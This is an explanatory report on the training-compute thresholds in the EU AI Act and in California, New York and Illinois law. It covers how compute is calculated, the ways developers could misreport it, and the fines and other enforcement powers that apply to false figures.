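# Penalties and enforcement incentives against misreporting training compute

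## How compute thresholds depend on developers' own figures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have set compute thresholds, and a company that trains a model with more operations than the threshold takes on legal duties that other companies do not have. The authorities that enforce these laws have no independent way to count the operations, so they depend on the company for the number. A developer that underreports its training compute may therefore escape the duties altogether, and the laws rely largely on penalties to discourage this.

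### What the number measures

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than the amount of work. The laws use very large amounts, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion operations.

There are two common ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both. One starts from the model. A language model consists of numerical parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through a body of text cut into short pieces called tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through the model and about four more for the correction that follows, which gives

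C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out just above 10^25 FLOP.

The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the share of that peak the chips reached on average. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and, in its worked example, assumes the chip reaches half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

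Legislators want to cover the most capable models, but capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so they use training compute as a proxy. The Commission's guidelines explain that compute is typically proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so one threshold can replace two, and that providers (the EU's term for companies that put models on its market) can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission gave these reasons for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps it decide whether a model is general-purpose, but they apply equally to the higher one. Companies also allocate computing power before a large training run begins, so they can know early whether a model will cross the threshold, whereas test scores come later. A high threshold also spares small firms. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the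 frontier, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk and should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The convenience the Commission cites is for the provider, and a number that the developer can easily estimate may not be easy for anyone else to check.

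### The thresholds

The EU's compute threshold is the lowest of those for the most capable models. *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The July 2026 amendments did not change that number. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and New York adopted the same one, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also uses this test, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives that law's dates. The US Commerce Department had earlier proposed the same number nationwide in the Federal Register (2024).

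| Law or proposal | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | In force? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, then duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Yes; duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Published transparency reports and incident reports to the state; a published safety framework for large frontier developers | Yes; enacted September 2025 | AGORA |
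| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same as California, with an ownership statement from large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and reporting duties, with a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
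| US Commerce Department proposal | More than 10^26 operations in a training run | Quarterly notice to the department, then answers to its questions | No; never final | Federal Register |

In California and New York, a "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a model above the compute threshold and has annual revenue above $500 million. The Commerce proposal has lapsed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* notes that the Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, and Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* records that President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025.

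### Reported and self-assessed status

A compute threshold, set as a number of operations, can trigger a legal duty in two ways. With reported status, the developer must tell an authority that it has crossed the threshold, and the authority acts on that report. With self-assessed status, the developer works out for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside the company receives a compute figure.

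The AI Act relies on providers to report when their models meet its compute threshold. Article 52 in the European Commission's consolidated text gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it becomes known that the model will. The notice must contain the information needed to show this, which according to the guidelines means a figure in FLOP to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The provider should make its first estimate before the main training run starts.

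But only a provider whose estimate is above the threshold has to file anything. Under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate is below it is only expected to keep monitoring its compute use. So a provider that wanted to hide a model from the Commission would normally record a low estimate and stay silent, rather than submit a false number. The estimate would reach the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, only if the office asked for it. Providers must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and hand it over on request, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. A low figure can help a provider avoid even this duty, because open-source models may be exempt if they are not classed as posing systemic risk.

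A provider can also benefit from underreporting its compute even when it admits exceeding the threshold. A provider that notifies the Commission may argue that its model, despite the compute, is not among the most advanced and should not carry the extra duties. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold when judging this argument, so a provider that reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 4 × 10^25 improves its chances of being released from the duties. The Commission may reverse its decision if it learns that the provider's information was substantially incorrect.

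Commerce's proposal also relied on companies' own reports. Each quarter, a company would have notified the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months, and then had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. For the next seven quarters, if it had no such run to report, it would have had to affirm that in writing. This requirement was useful because a false affirmation would give investigators a specific statement to disprove. But it applied only after a company's first notice, so a company that never filed one would not have had to affirm anything.

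Under the state laws, developers assess for themselves whether they are covered. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using or intended to use more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. SB 53 does not require developers to state training compute in these reports or in incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

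New York's ownership statement covers names, addresses and major owners. None of the filings that Wiley Rein describes includes a compute figure, although the state's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Clark Hill's *Illinois AI Safety Measures Act* says that the auditor must assess whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and have no financial conflict of interest. But the duty to hire an auditor falls on large frontier developers, and a company that has placed itself below the threshold will not think the duty applies to it.

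A false figure therefore has different effects in the EU and California. In the EU, it either keeps the developer from notifying the Commission or makes the notice inaccurate. In California, no official receives the figure, but a false one makes the developer appear to fall outside the statute, and the public doesn't get the transparency report that the developer should have published. To prove that violation, the state would first have to establish how much compute the developer used.

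A developer that understates its training compute without being detected can avoid the duties tied to the threshold entirely under California's SB 53, but only provisionally under the EU AI Act. SB 53 makes compute part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not one, however capable it is. Under the AI Act, compute only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. It can also designate a model that crossed the threshold without a notice, in which case the duties apply from the moment of crossing and the provider may face a fine.

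California's current definition depends on compute figures held in company records, and the legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

### Why the authority cannot see the true number

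In the hardware formula, the chip's peak speed is public, but the number of chips, the running time and the average utilization are in the developer's logs, or partly in the usage records of the cloud company that rented out the machines. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100 chips for 25 days. The run comes to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilization, which is above the EU threshold, but 9.6 × 10^24 at 45%, which is below it. An inspector who knew the exact number of chips and dates would still need the utilization figure to tell whether the model crossed the threshold.

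Outsiders also have difficulty estimating training compute from a model's parameter count and number of training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model, but its files do not show how many tokens it was trained on. For a model available only as an online service, outsiders see neither number. The total counted under the law can also include later fine-tuning and the generation of some training data, and the records for these may be kept elsewhere in the company.

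An authority may know little about how many companies exceed its thresholds, as Commerce's own estimate suggests. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. In September it estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds. The department may have known more than it published, because the estimate comes from an analysis of the effect on small businesses, which needed little precision, and covers owners of large computing clusters as well as model developers. Still, when Commerce added that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", it cited public tracking by the research group Epoch AI, not its own survey.

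The proposal would have partly remedied this by requiring anyone who acquired or possessed a networked cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, including cloud suppliers, to report it. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Commerce could have compared developers' reports with those from the machines' owners. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires cloud suppliers to file such reports.

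The Commission has stronger tools than the states for finding out how much compute a developer used. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and request access to a model for testing, though the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as its first choice. Tests can show that a model is suspiciously capable for its stated compute, but to count the training operations the AI Office still needs records held by others.

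A developer near a threshold has a reason to report low compute, and the authority cannot easily check that figure. A penalty deters misreporting only if its size, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the developer gains. If a false figure saves €10 million and one in ten false figures leads to a penalty, the penalty must exceed €100 million. A statute can set the maximum fine, but the chance of paying depends on what investigators can find and prove, and the gain depends on how much the developer expects the duties above the threshold to cost.

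## What counts as misreporting training compute

Whether a compute figure is false depends on what it should include and how it should be calculated. The European Commission has published several pages on both questions, while California's legislature wrote one sentence on what to include and nothing on how to calculate it. Some figures that look dishonest therefore result from a different way of counting.

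### From machine logs to a figure

The European Commission lets providers choose between the hardware method (C = N × L × H × U) and the architecture method (C ≈ 6 × P × D).

Utilization is the easiest hardware input to understate. Suppose a provider runs 5,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At 40% utilization, the run comes to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. At 35%, it comes to 9.0 × 10^24, which is under. The run reaches the threshold at about 39%. More providers may soon have to determine whether their models exceed it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months.

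Even a measured utilization figure can overstate the compute a provider must count. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. Engineers differ on whether to include this repeated work in utilization. A run that repeats every forward pass performs about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and the Commission lets providers leave out the extra two. If the 40% utilization above included full recomputation, the total the provider must count would be only 7.7 × 10^24 operations.

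Number formats cause a similar problem. An H100's rated peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the Commission uses the 16-bit peak. It counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A provider that measured utilization against the 8-bit peak but entered the 16-bit peak in the formula would halve its reported total.

The architecture method avoids these problems and can serve as a check on the hardware method. If the 5,000 chips trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilization must have been close to 40%, not the assumed 35%. But the factor-of-six shortcut suits only large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, the provider has to multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Neither formula specifies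 which activities the provider should count.

### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for the main training run, for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), and for generating synthetic data (training material produced by the same model or another one). A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

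*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader rule that isn't tied to any particular law. It would count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, except for free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.

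| Activity | European Commission | California Legislature | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run and ordinary fine-tuning | In | In | In |
| Fine-tuning purely for safety | In | In | Out, with a written justification |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | In | No explicit rule | In |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Out | No explicit rule | Out, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
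| Training existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | In | Disputed | In, unless the weights were openly available |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Out | No explicit rule | In, unless the parent was openly available |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Out | No explicit rule | In |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | Out | No explicit rule | In, unless purely for risk reduction |
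| Failed experiments | Out, if people only learned from them | No explicit rule | In, though basic research is a gray area |
| Recomputation to save memory | Out | No explicit rule | In |

The columns differ most on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a more capable "teacher". Casper and colleagues call omitting the teacher a loophole, citing DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. They also credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teachers, but the final version, published in July 2025, leaves them out.

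There is a fair argument for the Commission's choice. If the teacher's training compute always counted, every student of a very large model would cross the threshold, however small or weak the student was. But the choice also lets a student come close to its teacher's abilities while reporting a small fraction of the teacher's compute.

The exclusion covers only the teacher's training, though, so the compute used to generate data with it still counts. For example, a teacher with one trillion parameters might write five trillion tokens, of which the provider keeps the best two trillion to train a student with 100 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the five trillion tokens take 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the student's total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,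 which is above the threshold. A provider that counted only the tokens it kept would get 5.2 × 10^24.

Casper and colleagues would treat safety work more leniently than either law does. For example, they would exempt fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a developer near a threshold has no reason to do less of it. The Commission counts any compute that directly updates the model's parameters, whatever the purpose. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers can present ordinary capability work as safety work to get the exemption, so they would require a justification that an auditor can examine.

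Curl (2025) argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that California's sentence leaves two large questions open. One is whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's downloadable model must count the compute used to train the original. Curl thinks the statute seems to require this. On that reading, Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service, and it couldn't calculate the total because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's compute. But the definition of a frontier developer suggests otherwise, because it covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and Airbnb itself would have used very little.

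Curl warns that developers could use distillation to bypass the law by training a large teacher model and releasing only a smaller student. This gap looks narrower when one company trains both models, because a developer that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whether or not it releases the teacher. It avoids only the transparency report on the student. If another company trained the teacher, the student's developer may escape the statute completely.

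State officials have yet to settle either point. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the definitions until June 2026. The department must aim to recommend tests that are simple and that developers can apply before training begins. Counting the compute of teacher and base models would close gaps in the law, but it would make the test more complicated and harder to apply before training.

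### Five ways to misreport

Suppose the provider of the student model above has finished training, and the model's true total under the Commission's rule is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider could misreport in any of five ways.

- Not notifying: the provider knows that the model has crossed the threshold and files nothing.
- Notifying late: it sends an accurate notice, but after the two-week deadline has passed.
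- Stating a false number: the AI Office asks for the total and the provider answers 8 × 10^24, a figure that its own records contradict.
- Omitting a component: it answers 5.2 × 10^24, leaving out the three trillion tokens it generated and threw away.
- Giving a true number with a misleading method: it reports 1.1 × 10^25 but describes nearly all of this as ordinary training on web text.

A provider might misdescribe its training method to persuade the European Commission that its model, despite the compute, was not among the most advanced, when an accurate description would reveal that the model had learned from a much stronger one. The Commission strongly advises providers who contest their classification to describe their training techniques. It can reverse a decision in the provider's favor because of "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information", which corresponds closely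 to an omitted component, a false number and a misleading description of the method.

Each type of misreporting requires different proof. If a provider never notified, an investigator has to establish the true total. If it notified late, the investigator has to show when the notification period began. That can be before the model crosses the threshold, once the provider knows that it will, so the evidence lies in budgets, chip reservations and internal forecasts. A false number is easiest to prove when the company's files contain a different one. An omission is harder to spot because every operation in the figure took place and repeating the arithmetic gives the same answer. The investigator has to find the missing activity and then show that the rule covers it.

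The itemized reports that Casper and colleagues propose would make omissions easier to prove. A developer would list each activity separately, with its calculation, its estimates and the reason for any exemption. Leaving out the discarded tokens would require a false or missing entry under data generation. The Commission asks for a single total and a description of the method, which leaves more room for a provider to be vague. Casper and colleagues note that itemizing would burden developers and that giving regulators sensitive information creates a security risk.

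The same conduct can fall under two of these headings. A provider that leaves discarded tokens out of its compute total, concludes that it is below the threshold and stays silent has failed to notify because of that omission. The incomplete figure becomes a statement to an authority only when the provider hands it over. Providers now have occasion to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

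The list is shorter in California because developers don't have to report a compute figure to the state. Failing to publish the transparency report is the nearest equivalent to not notifying, and publishing it after the model's release is the equivalent of notifying late. The California Legislature prohibited materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. A false compute figure on a company's website would breach that rule only if it misled readers about one of those subjects.

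### Honest error and lawful avoidance

An error is honest if the developer believed the figure and had reasonable grounds for believing it. A developer that guesses low and never checks its logs may believe its figure, but it has no grounds for doing so. Records are the natural evidence on both points. The European Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, their method and the uncertainty in the result, and it tolerates an overall error of up to 30%.

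Some uncertainty in reported compute is unavoidable. A developer that buys synthetic data from a rival's online model won't know how many parameters that model has, so it can't calculate the compute used to generate the text. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating it from what the developer knows and the market price of compute. They also propose a separate threshold for money spent, partly because an auditor can check an invoice even when nobody can count the operations it paid for.

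The direction of a company's errors also helps show whether they are honest. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate compute, so it is suspicious if a company's estimates are always too low and always just below a threshold, although a few models are too small a sample to prove much.

Lawful avoidance differs from error because the reported figure is correct. A provider may stop training at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the extra duties and accurately report that figure. It may also choose techniques that add less to the compute counted under the rule, such as distillation. Legislators may regret the result, and the Commission can still designate a capable model as posing systemic risk, but the provider hasn't deceived anyone. It would be misreporting if the provider lowered the reported figure without lowering the compute that the rule counts.

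### Hard cases

An honest estimate can prove wrong once training begins. Suppose the provider with 5,000 chips forecasts 9.0 × 10^24 because it plans on 35% utilization, which its previous run achieved. Two weeks into training, it sees from its logs that utilization is a steady 40%, so the run will pass 10^25 on day 59. The original estimate doesn't become misreporting. But the European Commission expects providers to monitor both actual and expected compute, so the duty to notify begins when the provider can see that the run will cross the threshold, about six weeks before it does. A provider that kept relying on the old forecast would be failing to notify.

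A model can cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP reporting threshold after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of one lifecycle. If the finished model had used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider later added 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider would have to notify the Commission. California's rule also adds later training to the original run.

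Misreporting is harder to define when the rules are ambiguous. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic samples that a provider discards, but not the compute used in failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the provider discards the results. Suppose a provider generates ten batches of text, each with slightly different instructions, and trains on only the best one. The other nine could be discarded samples or failed experiments, and the provider chooses the second reading because it gives a figure below the threshold.

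That motive doesn't make the figure false. Taxpayers routinely choose favorable readings of tax law, and the guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A reading is defensible if a competent person could hold it without knowing which answer the company wanted. The provider's reading is weak if all ten batches were candidates for the training set from the start, since it then needed all ten to find the best, just as it needs all 100 samples to find the best ten. The reading is stronger if nine were small trials that taught the engineers to write better instructions. The Commission's general rule, to count whatever contributed to capabilities, also favors inclusion in close cases.

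A provider that discloses a defensible reading of the rules alongside its figure has not misreported, even if the Commission or a court later rejects that reading. If it hides the reading, it may have given a misleading account of its method. A provider whose reading puts its model below the threshold files no notice in which to disclose it, so its internal records have to show that it adopted the reading at the time and applied it consistently. A provider that counts rejected batches as experiments for one model and as samples for the next, choosing whichever gives the lower total, will struggle to show that it believed either reading.

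Publishing data raises a similar problem. The Commission excludes the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Read literally, the exclusion would let the provider of the student model cut its total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^24 by posting all five trillion tokens online. But the provider knows exactly which text it generated, so that reason doesn't apply. Casper and colleagues anticipated this and suggest that regulators may want to count resources that the developer released within, say, six months before development began.

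Finally, a figure can be correct under one rule and false under another, even within the EU guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, it means the cumulative total. The student model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^24 under the narrow definition and 1.1 × 10^25 under the broad one. A provider that gave the narrow figure when asked about systemic risk would omit almost nine tenths of the total.

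A developer's compute figure can be higher under California law than under EU rules, or lower. Suppose a developer's chips perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a training run, a quarter of them recomputation. The EU excludes recomputation, so the figure there is 9 × 10^25. California's statute has no such exclusion and refers to the computing for the training run, so the developer is probably above the state's threshold of 10^26 and would be wrong to rely on its EU figure there. Another developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate private data. It should report 1.1 × 10^26 to the Commission, but it could reasonably consider itself outside the California law, which doesn't mention data generation. Its two positions would differ by 3 × 10^25 operations even though it had lied to neither regulator. Curl expects New York's attorney general to face the same questions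 of definition, and New York could answer them differently.

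## Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover (annual revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a provider lied about its training compute or neglected the duties that come with it. A company that gives a national authority in the EU false information about an AI product can be fined up to 1% of its turnover, but that limit doesn't apply to training compute because the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models.

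### How a false figure reaches the Commission

Suppose a provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion plans a training run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It must estimate the compute before the run starts, and because the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission requires providers to send the notice through EU SEND, a platform that protects the authenticity and integrity of documents, so a provider that submitted a false figure could hardly deny later that it had sent it.

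Suppose the provider records an estimate of 9 × 10^24 and files nothing, so the Commission will see the figure only if it asks. *Article 91* in the European Commission's consolidated text lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. An independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but it remains fully responsible for what they write.

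For checking training compute, requests for documents matter more than the Commission's power to test models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission must conduct its cases, describes access for testing that can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. Its examples include source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, but not the logs of the training run. An official who wants those logs will probably have to request them as documents.

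The AI Office also talks to providers informally, and may open a structured dialogue before sending a formal request. A provider may therefore give a false figure in a meeting or an email without having been formally asked for it. Whether the Commission could fine the provider for that depends on how one line of Article 101 is interpreted.

### The four grounds for a fine

*Article 101* in the European Commission's consolidated text lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently did any of the following:

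- (a) infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- (b) failed to comply with an Article 91 request, or "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information";
- (c) failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- (d) failed to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider for negligence without proving that it intended to deceive, but a careful provider can point to the 30% margin of error in the guidelines.

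Point (a) plainly covers the provider that files nothing, because Article 52 required it to notify the Commission. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that it may fine a provider for this. A late notice breaches the same article. The false estimate will usually cause other breaches too. A provider that treats its model as below the threshold is unlikely to assess systemic risks or report serious incidents, as Article 55 requires. If it writes 9 × 10^24 in its technical documentation, it also breaches Article 53.

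A notice that contains a false figure, such as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the true total is 4 × 10^25, is a harder case, but it seems to breach Article 52 and fall under point (a). Article 52 requires the notice to demonstrate that the model meets the threshold, and a figure that contradicts the provider's own records doesn't demonstrate anything. The Commission also needs the true figure to judge any claim that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider could argue that 1.2 × 10^25 is enough because it is also above the threshold, and the Court of Justice has not yet had to decide the question.

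### Does point (b) cover only replies to requests?

The second half of point (b), which covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it covers only information supplied in reply to an Article 91 request. On the broad reading, it covers any information that a provider gives the Commission under the Act, which would include a false training compute figure.

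There is good support for the narrow reading, under which the fine for false information covers only replies to Commission requests. The phrase about false information shares a sentence with Article 91 requests, and Article 91 obliges the Commission to warn providers about fines for false information when it sends a request. A provider that volunteers a figure gets no such warning. The Commission's short summary of Article 101, which isn't legally binding, also mentions only "requested information". EU merger law has separate grounds for fining false statements in a notification and false replies to requests, while the AI Act has no separate ground for false notifications. Courts also tend to read penalties narrowly when the wording is unclear.

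The main argument for the broad reading comes from Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities and penalizes false information "in reply to a request". Article 101 omits those words, and a court could conclude that the legislators left them out deliberately. The implementing regulation also provides some support, because it requires a provider's written defense to the Commission to be correct, complete and not misleading. The defense is not a reply to an Article 91 request, so on the narrow reading a provider could break that rule without risking a fine under point (b).

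The text doesn't settle which reading is correct, but the Commission can make the ambiguity matter less by formally requesting the compute figure. A provider that gave 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a meeting would then have to correct the figure or repeat it in a reply, which point (b) covers on either reading. The ambiguity still matters when the AI Office believes a false statement and never follows it up.

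| What the provider does | Ground for a fine | Strength of the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Files no notice, or files it late | Point (a), for breaching Article 52 | Clear |
| Files a notice with a figure that is too low but above the threshold | Point (a); also point (b) on the broad reading | Good, but untested |
| Gives a false figure in reply to an Article 91 request | Point (b) | Clear |
| Puts a false figure in its technical documentation | Point (a), for breaching Article 53 | Clear for models with systemic risk |
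| Gives a false figure in an informal dialogue | Point (b) on the broad reading | Doubtful |

### One ceiling for the lie and the breach

Article 99 sets lower maximum fines for false information than for other breaches. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches. The maximum for a false reply to a national authority or a notified body (an organization that certifies high-risk AI products) is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies in both cases. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of €100 million for lying to a national authority and €300 million for lying to the Commission.

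The difference is greater for small firms. Under Article 99, a small company's ceiling is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €200,000 for a false reply to a national authority. Article 101 has no such rule, so the ceiling is €15 million for every provider with a turnover below €500 million. For this start-up, that would equal nine months' revenue. Such a case is possible because an AI developer can spend a great deal of investors' money before it earns much. The Commission would still have to keep the fine proportionate.

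For a fast-growing provider, the maximum fine may also depend on when the Commission makes its decision. Article 101 refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year", which in competition cases normally means the year before the decision, not the year before the breach. If the same applies here, the maximum fine for a provider whose turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion while it conceals its compute would rise from €150 million to €600 million.

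A provider that has done nothing else wrong has a strong reason to answer truthfully, because lying alone could cost it up to 3% of turnover. But a provider that has failed to notify may already face a fine that large, and if the Commission applies a single ceiling to the whole case, lying about the missing notice doesn't raise the maximum. Economists call this a problem of marginal deterrence, because someone who already expects the maximum penalty has little reason to avoid a further offense.

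How much this matters depends on how the Commission treats providers that admit a breach. Suppose it asks the €10 billion provider for its compute total a year after the provider crossed the threshold without reporting it. If a truthful answer would bring the full €300 million fine, lying lowers the expected fine whenever there is any chance the lie will go undiscovered. If a truthful answer would bring a €60 million fine and a discovered lie €300 million, lying lowers the expected fine only when the chance of discovery is below one in five. These calculations count only the fine.

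Article 101 gives little guidance on how much admitting a breach should reduce a provider's fine, and providers have no written promise of a reduction. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with any commitments the provider has made to it or in a code of practice. Article 99 has a longer list of factors, which includes cooperation, whether the company reported the breach itself, and how much it gained from the breach. The Commission can probably consider these under Article 101 too, since a concealed breach is graver than an admitted one and every fine must be "dissuasive".

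The Commission could also treat the missing notice and the false answer as separate breaches, each with its own ceiling, though Article 101 doesn't specify whether this is allowed. If it did, the provider could face fines of up to €600 million, and lying would again increase the amount it risked.

### What follows discovery

When the Commission designates an unreported model, the provider's extra duties date back to the day the model crossed the compute threshold. If the Commission instead designates a model for its capabilities, regardless of compute, the duties apply only from the day the provider learns of the decision. The longer a provider conceals that a model crossed the threshold, the more breaches it accumulates. If the model crossed the threshold in March 2027 and the Commission found out in March 2029, the provider would have missed two years of risk assessment that it could not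 do retroactively. The Commission also considers the length of the breach when it sets the fine.

A provider that doesn't notify the Commission may also lose its chance to contest the classification, because under Article 52 a provider presents its arguments that a model doesn't pose systemic risk "with its notification". The guidelines also allow a provider to request reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission designated on the basis of capabilities or impact.

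The Commission can also act against the model itself. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's consolidated text, it may request three sorts of measures:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious concern about a systemic risk;
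- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The Commission's power to request compliance steps does not cover Articles 52 and 55, so the Commission cannot use it to make a provider file a skipped Article 52 notice or carry out skipped Article 55 risk assessments. It can still designate the model without a notice and fine the provider for the missing assessments. It must evaluate the model before requesting specific safety measures. The Act requires only that a restriction or recall be "necessary and appropriate".

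A restriction could cost more than a fine. If the provider with €10 billion in annual revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, a complete withdrawal from that market would cost it about €5.5 million in sales per day, reaching the €300 million maximum fine after 55 days. But the Commission would struggle to justify such a measure for a false number alone. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier spoke of restrictions and recalls "in extreme cases" on 11 September 2026, but he was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, not misreporting. A recall would be easier to defend if the false figure had hidden a model that proved dangerous.

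A provider may be able to avoid such measures by offering commitments to reduce the risk. If it does so during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

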